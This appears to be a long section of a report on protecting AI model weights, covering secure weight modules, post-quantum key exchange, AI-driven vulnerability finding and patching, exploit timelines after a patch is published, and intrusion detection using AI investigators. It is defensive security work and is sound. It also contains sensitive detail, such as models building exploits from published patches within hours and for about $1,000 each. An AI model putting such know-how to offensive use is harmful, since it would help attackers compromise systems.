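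Even the most advanced TEE deployment relies on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. A secure weight module would be a more complete solution. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a device that stores the weights and does all the computation inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The module would have no operating system, hypervisor or drivers, and would accept only a few fixed commands for running the model. It develops the idea behind the hardware security module that RAND proposed for SL5.

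In one proposed design, the owner writes the weights once into a dedicated store. Fixed circuits carry them to the parts that do the arithmetic, and they have no path to the memory that holds inputs and outputs. A separate monitor checks that the chip performs only valid operations. The device is simple enough that engineers may be able to prove mathematically that it keeps the weights inside. Such a proof is impractical for an ordinary GPU.

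Gekker and colleagues think a complete module is probably several years from production. Leading firms estimate that just developing tamper resistance against the most capable states would take 18 months to four years. A module with write-once storage would also be little use for training, which changes the weights at every step. And a customer could still train an imitation on the model's answers, which hardware around the weights can't prevent.

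### If the cryptography itself weakens

All of these protections depend on sound cryptography. If that cryptography weakens, a thief who kept stolen ciphertext may be able to decrypt it. By then, newer models will usually have surpassed the stolen one, but a model that can help with dangerous tasks may still be dangerous ten years later.

A thief may be able to decrypt the weights without breaking the cipher that protects them. In the key release described earlier, the KMS encrypts a 32-byte data key with the enclave's public key and sends it across a network. Someone who has recorded that message and copied the encrypted weights needs to break only the public-key encryption to recover the data key and decrypt the weights.

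A large enough quantum computer could break common public-key methods such as RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Cryptographers have designed post-quantum algorithms to resist such attacks. Before adopting these algorithms, owners need to find out which ones their systems currently use for key exchange, key wrapping, certificates and attestation signatures.

Key exchange and key wrapping should move to post-quantum algorithms first, because attackers can record those messages now and decrypt them later. The change protects only future messages. If an attacker may already have both the encrypted weights and a recording of the message that released their key, the owner can't make that copy safe again.

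Attestation signatures are less exposed to recording, since a forged report is useful only while a KMS still accepts it. But they may be harder to replace, because manufacturers build some of the keys into the chip and a software update may not be enough if an algorithm is broken. Buyers should ask vendors which post-quantum signatures their chips support and whether the whole certificate chain uses them.

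The SL5 draft requires two encryption devices from different suppliers, one after the other, on every network link between facilities. This protects against a fault in one supplier's product but not against a weakness in an algorithm that both devices use. The draft does not require the devices to use different algorithms, so a buyer would have to specify that separately.

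## Using AI models to find and fix security flaws

A TEE gives the program its owner has approved access to the weights, so a bug in that program could expose them. The drivers, schedulers and firmware around the program have bugs too. Finding serious bugs used to take rare skills and a lot of time, but AI models have greatly reduced the effort required. People still have to confirm what the models report, approve the fixes and install them, and these steps now cause most of the delay.

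### From a suspected flaw to a tested fix

Suppose Larch, the model developer in the earlier example, wants to check the loader that decrypts its weights inside the TEE. An AI model reads the loader's source code and a description of who might attack it. Chrome's developers keep such descriptions in files beside the code, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026). The description is especially important for a TEE because the loader, unlike most software, must not trust the machine it runs on. Without this information, a model could dismiss a serious flaw as harmless.

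The model then proposes a flaw, for example that an overlong reply from an outside server could overwrite part of the loader's memory. Models give different answers on different runs, so the Chrome team scans the same code several times and has a separate "critic" model check the results. Repetition can also make up for a weaker model. ThaiCERT's *Google Launches Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, an AI Model for Cybersecurity* (2026) explains that CodeMender, Google's agent for repairing code, can call a small model several times and combine the results into one report.

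Next, the system has to show that the flaw is real by running the program on an isolated machine and trying to trigger the problem. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* describes this step for the predecessor of the company's current tool, Codex Security. A test that crashes the loader every time is much stronger evidence than a convincing explanation. Some flaws don't cause a crash. For example, if a KMS policy exempts one account from attestation, the test has to use that account to obtain a dummy key. The isolation also needs to be strong. The security company Trail of Bits warns that a virtual machine alone may not contain an advanced AI agent.

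OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a system that searches for variants of known flaws. Each finding goes through two checks for false positives, a check for duplicates and a final decision on whether the evidence is good enough to report. One mistake can produce many reports, so the system removes duplicates before anyone spends time on them.

To write a patch, the model has to find the cause, which may be far from where the program crashed. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) describes a case where the crash report showed a write past the end of a block of memory, but the mistake was in how the program tracked nested elements in an XML file. An extra check at the point of the crash might have stopped that one crash without fixing the mistake. Chrome's system generates several candidate fixes, and the critic chooses among them.

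The system then repeats the test that triggered the flaw and runs regression tests, which check that the rest of the program still works. CodeMender also compares the behaviour of the old and new versions and uses fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs.

Finally, a person reviews the evidence and the patch. At Larch, the fix isn't complete until the new loader's measurement has replaced the old one in the KMS policy.

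### Where to start

A developer can't check everything at once, so the best places to start are those where a single flaw exposes the model weights and the developer can fix it without waiting for anyone else.

| Component | What a flaw could give an attacker | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave loader | Readable weights on a machine that passes attestation | Code that handles network replies, customers' requests and crashes |
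| KMS policies | The key to the weights | Requests that succeed without attestation, and who can edit the policy |
| Drivers | Control of the confidential virtual machine, and through it the GPU | Code that accepts data from the host |
| Cluster schedulers and container software | Other jobs' data and credentials | Escapes from containers, and jobs that can pose as other jobs |
| Management firmware | Lasting control of the host | Remote login, and updates without a valid signature |

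The loader comes first because it handles readable weights and belongs to the developer. It should also be small enough to check thoroughly. KMS policies are even shorter, so a developer may be able to check every case. Popa and Flynn write that CodeMender's tools include SMT solvers, which determine whether any input can satisfy a set of logical conditions. Larch could use one to check whether the policy would ever release the key to a request without a valid attestation.

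Drivers and schedulers contain far more code, much of it written by other organisations. Firmware is last on the list only because the developer can rarely repair it. A firmware flaw could still be very serious, so the developer should at least check that the management processors are on a separate network and have the latest updates.

Anthropic (2026) lists flaws that its models have already found in open-source software, including software of these kinds. A flaw in Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines, could let a virtual machine access the host's memory outside its permitted area. Another in runc, which starts containers on many Kubernetes systems, could let a malicious container image write to the host's files. A flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL made it accept shortened AES-GCM tags in one message format. NVIDIA's confidential mode also relies on AES-GCM tags to detect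 tampering.

### What the large programmes have found

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. The contest was for systems that find and patch flaws without human help. Companies now use such systems on their main products.

Google's Big Sleep agent found flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 2025. The following year, the Chrome team built a system that searches the whole browser. It found a flaw more than 13 years old that could have let an attacker who controlled one part of the browser read files on the user's computer. Google now runs Big Sleep and CodeMender on new changes every 24 hours, and in May 2026 this process stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users.

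OpenAI's Codex Security does similar work on customers' code. OpenAI also started Patch the Planet, which pairs its models with experts who help open-source maintainers. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic wouldn't release to the public because of its hacking ability. Anthropic also used the model to scan open-source software. The table combines figures from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) and Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026).

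| Programme | Code | Flaws found or reported | Fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Chrome 149 and 150 | Mostly its own | Not stated | 1,072 |
| Mozilla, using Mythos Preview | Its own browser, Firefox 150 | 271 | 271 |
| Codex Security, March to June 2026 | More than 30,000 codebases | Not stated | More than 70,000 that people marked as fixed |
| Patch the Planet, first week | 19 open-source projects | Hundreds | 64 proposed code changes, with dozens of patches merged |
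| Anthropic's open-source scan, to 2 November 2026 | 680 projects | 5,087 reported | 629 |

The rows count different things, and many of the Codex Security findings may be minor. But organisations clearly fix their own code much faster than volunteers can fix open-source projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives this as a main reason why businesses patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with the company's commercial tool, while open-source fixes lagged. Larch can expect quick fixes to its loader, but slower ones to many of the libraries the loader depends on.

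Anthropic's figures show that reviewing, reporting and patching flaws lag behind finding them. By November, its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 had been reported to maintainers after this review. Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report the rest sooner. It sent maintainers another 3,225 findings without the outside review, sometimes at their request. Only about 12% of all reported flaws had a known patch.

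The firms' confirmation rate of 94.2% may overstate how useful the reports are. It counts flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix because, for example, an attacker can't normally reach the code. The reviewers also prioritized findings that looked serious, so the rate may differ for the other 31,590 candidates.

The models also tend to overrate the severity of flaws. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same flaws. A security team that followed Claude's ratings would have treated many moderate flaws as urgent. Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws while its detailed ledger listed 202.

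Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* criticised Anthropic for withholding details and expecting outsiders to trust it. Withholding them at first makes sense because publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding so that others can later check that the details haven't changed, but the hash can't establish whether the flaw was real or serious.

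### Whether newer models are better at finding flaws

Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* assessed the public evidence on both. The research group combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. Epoch AI concluded that this was a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws.

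The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Among 21 organisations, the number of published high and critical vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. However, Glasswing included up to $100 million in model credits, so organisations were searching much harder than before. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then reported five problems, but only one was a real vulnerability, and it was minor. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more advanced flaws than earlier tools had. Because curl is a single project and one of the most heavily audited, this result is weak evidence of how many flaws remain in a typical GPU driver or scheduler.

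Epoch AI thinks the practical gain may be fewer false alarms. A model that can build a working exploit for a flaw can prove that the flaw is real. Cloudflare, a Glasswing partner, found 2,000 bugs and considered the model's false positive rate better than that of human testers. Fewer false alarms could be more useful to a small security team than a longer list of possible flaws.

### What false reports cost

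Suppose a model produces 1,000 reports, 30% of them real, and an engineer needs two hours to check each one. The team spends 2,000 hours to confirm 300 flaws, or 6.7 hours per real flaw. If an automatic test first discards 90% of the 700 false reports and none of the real ones, the team checks the remaining 370 in 740 hours, or about 2.5 hours per real flaw.

The test might also discard some real flaws. If it wrongly removed 10% of them, the team would confirm 270 flaws in 680 hours. That is still about 2.5 hours per flaw, so this measure would not show that 30 real flaws had been lost. A team should therefore have people check a random sample of the discarded reports. It can also plant known flaws in a copy of the code and count how many the test keeps.

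Better filtering alone can't reduce the time spent per flaw below two hours unless checking a real flaw also becomes faster. Chrome's engineers used to spend between five minutes and more than half an hour on each report. Their automated process now rejects spam and duplicates, reproduces the bug, adds a severity rating and assigns it to an engineer. Google estimates that this saves hundreds of hours a month.

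The 300 real flaws also need fixes. If each fix took an engineer eight hours, the team would need 2,400 hours, more than three times as long as the filtered reports would take. Automating the patches would then save more time than improving the filter further, provided the patches work.

### Whether AI-written fixes work

A patch can pass every automated test and still be wrong. Team Atlanta, which won DARPA's contest, tested newer coding agents for *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* and had to check the patches by hand to find such cases. The problem also occurs outside security. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes and would have rejected many that passed the tests.

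The most pessimistic results come from 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026). The company asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both now superseded, to fix six recent flaws, each of which required changes in several places. It varied the instructions and the accuracy of the information it gave the models. After excluding 400 attempts in which a model seemed to look up the official fix, 1Password had 6,080 patches to analyse:

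- 26% fixed the flaw and changed nothing else of importance.
- 20.1% fixed it but also changed how the program behaved, for example by rejecting valid inputs.
- 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one, or both.

The share of clean fixes rose to 31% with only accurate information and fell to 15% with wrong information about the cause or the fix. More than a third of the patches that fixed the flaw were fragile because they blocked a known way of reaching the dangerous code but left that code in place.

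Trail of Bits, which has published data from its own work, says the study misrepresents AI patching. According to flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, the study's automated grader was wrong about one time in three, and the study had no human baseline to compare with the 26%. People also made mistakes on two of the codebases involved. Linux maintainers released a fix that contained an error, and the maintainers of the web server freenginx replaced a Trail of Bits patch with one that let a client crash the program. 1Password later acknowledged that its constraints may have limited what the tools could do.

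The 26% success rate is therefore a poor estimate of how a well-designed system performs on ordinary flaws. The study does show that a bad diagnosis leads to bad patches, and that producing a patch costs much less than checking whether it works. An attempt cost $2.11 with one model and $2.81 with the other. At that success rate, a clean patch would cost roughly $8 to $11, plus the cost of identifying it among the failures.

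When a patch changes code that handles model weights, the reviewer should ask for an explanation of the flaw's cause and a test that fails before the patch and passes afterwards. The reviewer also needs to try other ways of reaching the same code. The model that wrote the patch shouldn't be the only one to check it, because it may miss the same problem twice.

AI-written code also adds new flaws. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked research into more secure code generation fifth in importance among all AI security priorities, one place below confidential computing. Scanning an existing codebase isn't enough if developers use AI to add code faster than anyone can review it. Google therefore now scans each change before it enters Chrome. The scan also looks for changes that make older code unsafe, such as removing a check that other code relied on.

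### Removing whole classes of flaw

Fixing flaws one at a time leaves the conditions that caused them in place. Many serious flaws are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory it should use, or uses memory it has already freed. Languages such as C and C++ allow these errors, while memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of them.

A developer can get some of this protection without switching programming languages. Popa and Flynn used CodeMender to add annotations to libwebp, an image library written in C. The annotations give the size of each block of memory, so the compiler can insert checks. Attackers had used a memory error in libwebp to break into iPhones without the user doing anything. With the annotations, that error and most others like it in the same code would at worst have crashed the program. A crash in a loader is much better than a leak, provided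 the crash handler doesn't write the weights to disk.

Run-time checks slow a program down, and Google expects them to bring shrinking improvements over the next few years. In the long term, it plans to replace the parts of Chrome that have had the most bugs, such as image decoders, with Rust code.

Google thinks advances in AI coding could speed up security projects that would once have taken years or never happened. It is also building a toolkit to make Rust a routine choice for new parts of Chrome.

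A rewrite in Rust doesn't remove every flaw. Rust allows "unsafe" sections in which the programmer is responsible for memory safety, and a driver needs some of these to communicate with hardware. Rust also can't prevent mistakes in logic, so a key service with no memory errors would still release the key to the wrong program if its policy allowed it. A new codebase may also lack fixes for rare problems that the old one accumulated over many years. Code that interprets untrusted data, such as the loader's network code, is a sensible place to start because memory errors do the most harm there and the old version can serve as a reference for testing.

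A machine-checked proof can show that a statement about a program holds for every input the statement describes, whereas tests try only particular inputs. A developer writes the statement precisely, such as "the service releases a key only after it has verified a signature from an approved processor". An AI model can help write the proof, and a small program called a proof checker verifies every step, so nobody has to trust the model to get the proof right.

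Several things can still go wrong:

- The statement may be incomplete. A proof that the key service checks signatures doesn't prove that it rejects old reports.
- The proof may describe the source code, while the compiler introduces a flaw into the finished program.
- The proof usually assumes that the processor works as documented. Attacks such as StackWarp break that assumption.
- Secrets can leak through timing or other side channels that the statement doesn't mention.
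- The proof checker may have a bug. Trail of Bits has described one in Lean, a popular proof checker, that allowed a bogus short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Reviewers need to read the statement being proved and its assumptions as carefully as the code. Proofs are most practical for small components with simple rules, such as the part of a key service that decides whether to release a key. A complete GPU driver is far too large for this and depends on too much undocumented hardware.

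### The time between a fix and its installation

Publishing a fix shows attackers where the flaw was. In Anthropic's tests on published patches, Mythos Preview turned 8 of 18 Firefox patches into working exploits. It also studied 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public, and built 8 complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), the slowest of the Windows exploits took about 5.7 hours.

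Less restricted models can also produce exploits. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on Firefox fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the model produced working exploits for six releases for roughly $1,000 each.

An AI cluster is harder to update than a browser. If updating and re-attesting a server takes 30 minutes, and the operator updates 50 servers at a time to keep 96% of the cluster running, the earlier cluster of 1,250 servers takes 12.5 hours to update. That is more than twice as long as the slowest Windows exploit took. This schedule works only for serving a model, because a training run that uses every server has to save a checkpoint and stop.

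RAND's 24-hour delay on changes to code that handles weights is meant to catch malicious changes, but it also gives attackers more time to exploit a published flaw. A developer could reduce this risk by planning emergency measures that don't change the code, such as disabling the affected feature, blocking outside requests or shutting down the service. Private code has an advantage because its fixes needn't be public until every server has them.

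Closed firmware is the hardest case. The Windows results show that attackers don't always need source code. A developer might also use AI to find a flaw in a server's firmware, but the developer can't install its own fix because secure boot accepts only firmware signed by the manufacturer. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a future in which organisations use AI to patch other companies' products without waiting for the vendor. For signed firmware, this would work only if the manufacturer gave up some control. Until then, buyers can ask for source code or an independent audit, and a contract that sets a deadline for security updates.

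### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Google argues that defenders can keep the advantage. Defenders can scan code before releasing it, while an attacker usually sees only the finished product. OpenAI's researchers reported three flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and Google fixed them within days of their introduction, so attackers had very little time to exploit them. Defenders also know how their systems fit together, and removing a class of flaw denies attackers every flaw of that kind. If old code contains a limited number of serious flaws, a thorough search should eventually make more hard to find, and the curl results suggest this can happen.

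Defenders also often get the strongest models first. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found the open model GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

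The opposing view is that a few months is too short. An attacker needs only one unpatched flaw, and most organisations patch slowly. Under Epoch AI's estimate, open models would reach Mythos Preview's April level in October or November. By then, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agrees with a warning from the Five Eyes intelligence agencies that these abilities can no longer be kept from malicious users. Safeguards on closed models don't help when an attacker can choose another model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in tests by the non-profit SaferAI.

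Epoch AI's review also gives some support to this view. The clearest improvement was in exploiting flaws, which helps attackers directly and helps defenders mainly by letting them confirm which flaws are real.

The balance between attackers and defenders probably differs across an AI developer's components. The developer has a strong advantage in its own loader and key policies, which are small, private and quick to fix. Attackers have the advantage in drivers and open-source libraries during the hours or days between a public fix and its installation, and in firmware, where that period can last months. Because AI models make flaws cheaper to find, a developer should spend some of the savings on installing updates faster and removing software it doesn't need.

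The developer's lead over open models also matters less against attackers at the top of RAND's scale. A state may have its own capable models and a store of unreported flaws. It could also try to steal an unreleased model from the developer. If it succeeded, it would have the same tool the developer was relying on to find flaws first.

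## Detecting intruders and insiders automatically

Automated detection is meant to catch attempted thefts that confidential computing and model-augmented security don't block, early enough to stop them. The main difficulty is that intrusions are very rare among the millions of harmless events in a data centre, so even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms.

### From a signal to a response

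Larch, the model developer in the earlier examples, first has to choose its signals, the kinds of event it will record. Guo and Tomlinson recommend monitoring how people use the cluster, which data and models they access, and how programs communicate with each other. For Larch, a reasonable list would be:

- every read or copy of weights and checkpoints, and every key that the KMS releases
- connections between machines, especially machines that have never communicated before
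- administrator actions, such as creating an account, changing permissions or turning off a log
- changes to firmware or to the settings of the management controllers
- requests to the public service, because someone may be collecting answers to train an imitation of the model

Each record should identify the person, program or AI agent responsible. If an agent works under an engineer's login, investigators can't tell which of them copied a file.

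An intruder who controls a machine can alter or delete the logs on it, so each machine should immediately send its records to a separate system that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. That system can include in each entry a hash of the previous one, so that if an entry is altered later, the hashes no longer match. It also needs its own administrators, because otherwise one stolen login would be enough to commit a theft and erase the evidence. An intruder may stop a machine from sending anything, so an alarm should be raised when a machine's records stop arriving. A compromised machine can also send false records, so for firmware, the hardware's signed measurements are better evidence than the machine's own logs.

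Software then uses the records to build a baseline of normal activity, such as how much data each account usually reads, at what times and from which machines. The idea dates back to at least 1980, when James P. Anderson proposed four signs that someone is using another person's account, quoted by Axelsson (1999) in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*: activity at unusual times, unusually frequent activity, an unusual volume of data, and unusual patterns of access to programs or data. But if an intruder is already active while the software is building the baseline, the intruder's activity counts as normal.

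Suppose an engineer's account reads a checkpoint at 3 a.m. from a machine the engineer has never used. This departs from the baseline, so the detector raises an alarm. An investigator (a person or an AI model) checks whether a training job had just failed, whether the engineer was on call, and where the data went. If the engineer was restarting a failed job, the investigator closes the alarm. If someone had logged in from an unfamiliar laptop a few minutes earlier, Larch should block the transfer and suspend the account.

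### What each method catches and misses

| Method | What it catches | What it misses | Common causes of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Known attacks, and actions that should never happen | Anything nobody wrote a rule for | Rules that also match ordinary work |
| Statistical anomaly detection | New attacks that change the volume, timing or direction of activity | Theft that looks like normal work or grows slowly | New experiments, new staff, hardware failures |
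| Decoy files and credentials | People and programs searching for something to steal | Someone who already knows where the weights are | Backup software and security scanners |
| Language models that investigate alarms | Attacks that become clear only when someone compares several logs | Attacks that raised no alarm, or whose evidence the model doesn't find | Legitimate work with no written explanation |

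Fixed rules work best for actions with no legitimate purpose. Larch's loader should never contact an outside address that isn't on its list, so a single attempt should trigger an alarm. But someone has to anticipate each attack and write a rule for it. AI models can do some of this work. Microsoft's *CTI-REALM* tested whether AI agents could read a report about an attack, explore the logs and write a working detection rule. Claude models took the top three places, with scores of 0.624 to 0.685 out of 1. Performance was 0.585 for Linux machines, 0.517 for a Kubernetes service and only 0.282 for cloud infrastructure, where an agent has to combine evidence from several sources. Many AI clusters run on Kubernetes or in the cloud, so their operators should expect to review AI-written rules carefully.

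Anomaly detection doesn't require anyone to predict the attack, but it flags unusual behavior, which may be harmless. A researcher who starts a new project, for example, may suddenly read ten times as much data as before. It may also miss a thief who copies files at the usual time, from the usual machine and in the usual amounts.

A decoy is a file or login that no legitimate user needs. Larch could create a file that looks like a checkpoint but contains random numbers, or leave a login in a configuration file that no program uses. Anyone who opens the file or tries the login deserves attention. Decoys produce few false alarms once Larch has excluded its own backup and scanning software, and they can catch an insider who is looking around. They don't help against an insider who knows which files and logins are fake, so only a few people should have a list of the decoys.

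A language model that investigates alarms usually comes after the other methods and depends on them, because it has nothing to investigate until they raise an alarm. It can explain why an odd event was harmless, or connect an unusual login on one machine with a large file transfer on another.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a cluster records 10 million events a day and 10 of them belong to an intrusion. A detector that catches 90% of the intrusion events and flags 0.1% of the harmless ones would raise 9 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a thousand would be real. Spending ten minutes on each alarm would take almost 1,700 hours a day.

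This is the base-rate problem, and Axelsson's paper is the classic account of it for intrusion detection. The general formula, from Bayes' theorem, is:

share of alarms that are real = (*D* × *I*) ÷ (*D* × *I* + *F* × *H*)

*D* is the share of intrusion events that the detector catches, *I* is the number of intrusion events, *F* is the false alarm rate and *H* is the number of harmless events. *H* is far larger than *I*, so *F* has to be tiny. For half the alarms in the example to be real, the detector could raise only 9 false alarms among 10 million events, a rate of about 0.00009%.

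Axelsson imagined a small site with a million log records a day and two intrusions that each left ten records. Even if the detector caught everything, it would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering the detection rate to 70% reduced that share only to 58%, because it depends much more on false alarms than on missed events. He doubted that even fixed rules, thought to be the most resistant to false alarms, could be that precise and still catch most intrusions. He also thought that staff who kept seeing false alarms would learn to ignore all alarms, even if they had time to check every one. Axelsson acknowledged that his traffic figures were assumptions, but data centres now record far more events than his imagined site.

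A second stage of checking that keeps 95% of the true alarms and rejects 99% of the false ones would leave about 100 false alarms, and 8% of the remaining alarms would be real. Two analysts working full shifts could just about check them all.

| Setup | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, false alarm rate 0.1% | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| The same, with a second stage | 8.6 | 100 | 8% |
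| Catches 90%, false alarm rate 0.00009% | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| Catches 10%, false alarm rate 0.0001% | 1 | 10 | 9% |

The 8% figure assumes that the two stages make independent errors, which may be too optimistic. If both stages use the same logs, an event that causes an error in one may also cause an error in the other. If the second stage rejected only 90% of the false alarms, 1,000 would remain and fewer than 1% of alarms would be real.

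The last row of the table shows a different way to reduce false alarms. Catching one event in an intrusion may be enough for Larch to start an investigation. If the chances are independent, a strict detector with a 10% chance of catching each of the ten events has a 65% chance of catching at least one. It raises 10 false alarms a day instead of 10,000. The true chance of catching an intruder is probably lower, because a real intruder's actions often resemble each other, but a team can run several strict detectors that look for different things.

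Another way is to favour signals with few harmless events. A KMS might release keys only 50 times a day, so a person could compare every release with the list of servers that started. Decoys also produce few harmless events, because almost nobody has a legitimate reason to use them.

All of these figures are based on one intrusion a day. With one intrusion a year, the two-stage system would raise about 36,500 false alarms and 8.6 true ones, so about one alarm in 4,300 would be real.

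### How well AI agents investigate

An AI agent could serve as the second stage. Researchers have tested agents on several kinds of security work, and the scores depend heavily on how much help the agent gets.

*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), a project of Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, tested models with multiple-choice questions about malware and threat reports. A model had to select every correct option and no others. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) had agents search 57 tables of logs from a fictional company to answer 589 questions about eight simulated attacks. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) used BOTS v1, an older public contest in which investigators reconstruct a website defacement and a ransomware attack.

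In those tests, each question tells the agent roughly what to look for. In *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026), an agent had to find the malicious events among 75,000 to 135,000 raw log records without such hints. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested the second-stage task itself. Its agents started with one alarm, searched the surrounding logs, and either dismissed the alarm or passed it to an analyst.

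| Source | Task | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deason and colleagues | Questions about malware | Range across models | 23% to 34% correct |
| Deason and colleagues | Questions about images of threat reports | Range across models | 43% to 53% correct |
| Wu and colleagues | Questions about attacks in a company's logs | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.606 out of 1 |
| Wu and colleagues | The same | GPT-5.1 | 0.582 out of 1 |
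| Kassianik and colleagues | BOTS v1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9% of points |
| Kassianik and colleagues | The same | GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.1% of points |
| Kassianik and colleagues | The same | Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% of points |
| Chona and colleagues | Finding malicious events without hints | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% of events |
| Tsegai and colleagues | Sorting 1,247 alarms | GPT-4.1, five common agent designs | Missed 40.4% to 70.2% of attack alarms |
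| Tsegai and colleagues | The same | GPT-4.1, new agent design | Missed 3.1% of attack alarms |

Newer models have already replaced all of these, and progress has been fast. On Wu and colleagues' test, the older GPT-4o scored 0.293, less than half of Claude Opus 4.5's 0.606. The test gives partial credit to an agent that finds some of the clues but not the answer, so a score of 0.606 doesn't mean that the agent answered 60.6% of the questions correctly.

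The BOTS v1 scores are nearly perfect, but some models may have seen the answers in training. When Kassianik and colleagues took away the logs and all other tools, Claude Opus 4.8 still earned 50% of the points from the questions alone. Claude Fable 5 earned only 14.6%, so its 88.4% score with tools is better evidence of skill at investigation. For 23 of the 31 questions, the agents also received the findings from earlier steps. Larger budgets helped little. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending limit raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored much higher than DeepSeek v4 Flash with about an eighth as many tool calls.

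Searching unaided is much harder for the models. To pass Chona and colleagues' test, a model had to find at least half the malicious events for every type of attacker tactic, and none of the five models did. MSSP Alert's *New Simbian Benchmark Shows Cyber Defense Limits of AI Models* reports an average of 46% for Claude Opus 4.6, which seems to come from scoring the same benchmark differently. Simbian, which created the benchmark, sells AI security products and has an interest in showing that a general model isn't enough by itself. Even so, the gap between 3.8% and the scores on guided questions is too large to dismiss. For now, Larch should use language models to investigate alarms from other detectors and not rely on them to find intruders in raw logs.

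Tsegai and colleagues also found that empty search results were the biggest reason their agents missed attacks. The agents tended to treat an empty result as evidence that the alarm was false, although they might have searched in the wrong place. One common design, in which the model alternates between reasoning and searching, dismissed 98.6% of attack alarms when its searches found no records and 30.3% when at least one search found something. Asking a model to review its own decision led to more mistakes. In one design, the review corrected 16 mistakes but introduced 79.

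Their own design, AIDA, divides the work among four agents. One plans the investigation and proposes a decision, one runs the searches, one challenges the proposal without seeing the reasoning behind it, and one acts as judge. The judge can dismiss an alarm only if there is positive evidence that the activity was harmless or the search was thorough enough. Otherwise, it can ask for another round of searching. With the same GPT-4.1 model, AIDA missed 3.1% of attack alarms instead of 40.4% or more. The published scores imply that it passed on about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alarms, or 1.2%.

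Those rates are close to the ones assumed for the second stage above, but the benchmark is easier than Larch's problem because about 18% of its alarms came from real attacks. As a result, 95% of the alarms that AIDA passed on were real. With the 9 true and 10,000 false alarms in the earlier example, the same error rates would leave about 117 false alarms, and only 7% of the alarms passed on would be real.

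The alarms were also easy to tell apart in hindsight. Two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alarms and none of the harmless ones. A filter that passed on only the alarms from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attack alarms with no false positives, slightly better than AIDA. The agents didn't know this in advance, and the comparison between designs is still fair because they all faced the same alarms. But the attacks in the benchmark were mostly noisy scans of a website, and an insider copying a checkpoint would look very different.

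Other results depend on how researchers prepare the evidence. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 was almost perfect at recognising false alarms, but the test sets had only 100 and 35 alarms, and the agent received the relevant network recording. An agent can also reach the right decision without investigating, by repeating the information in the alarm, which *SIR-Bench* (2026) calls "alert parroting". Buyers should therefore ask for evidence that the agent found information that wasn't in the alarm, and test it on a few weeks of their own alarms before letting it dismiss any.

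### Why AI clusters are hard to watch

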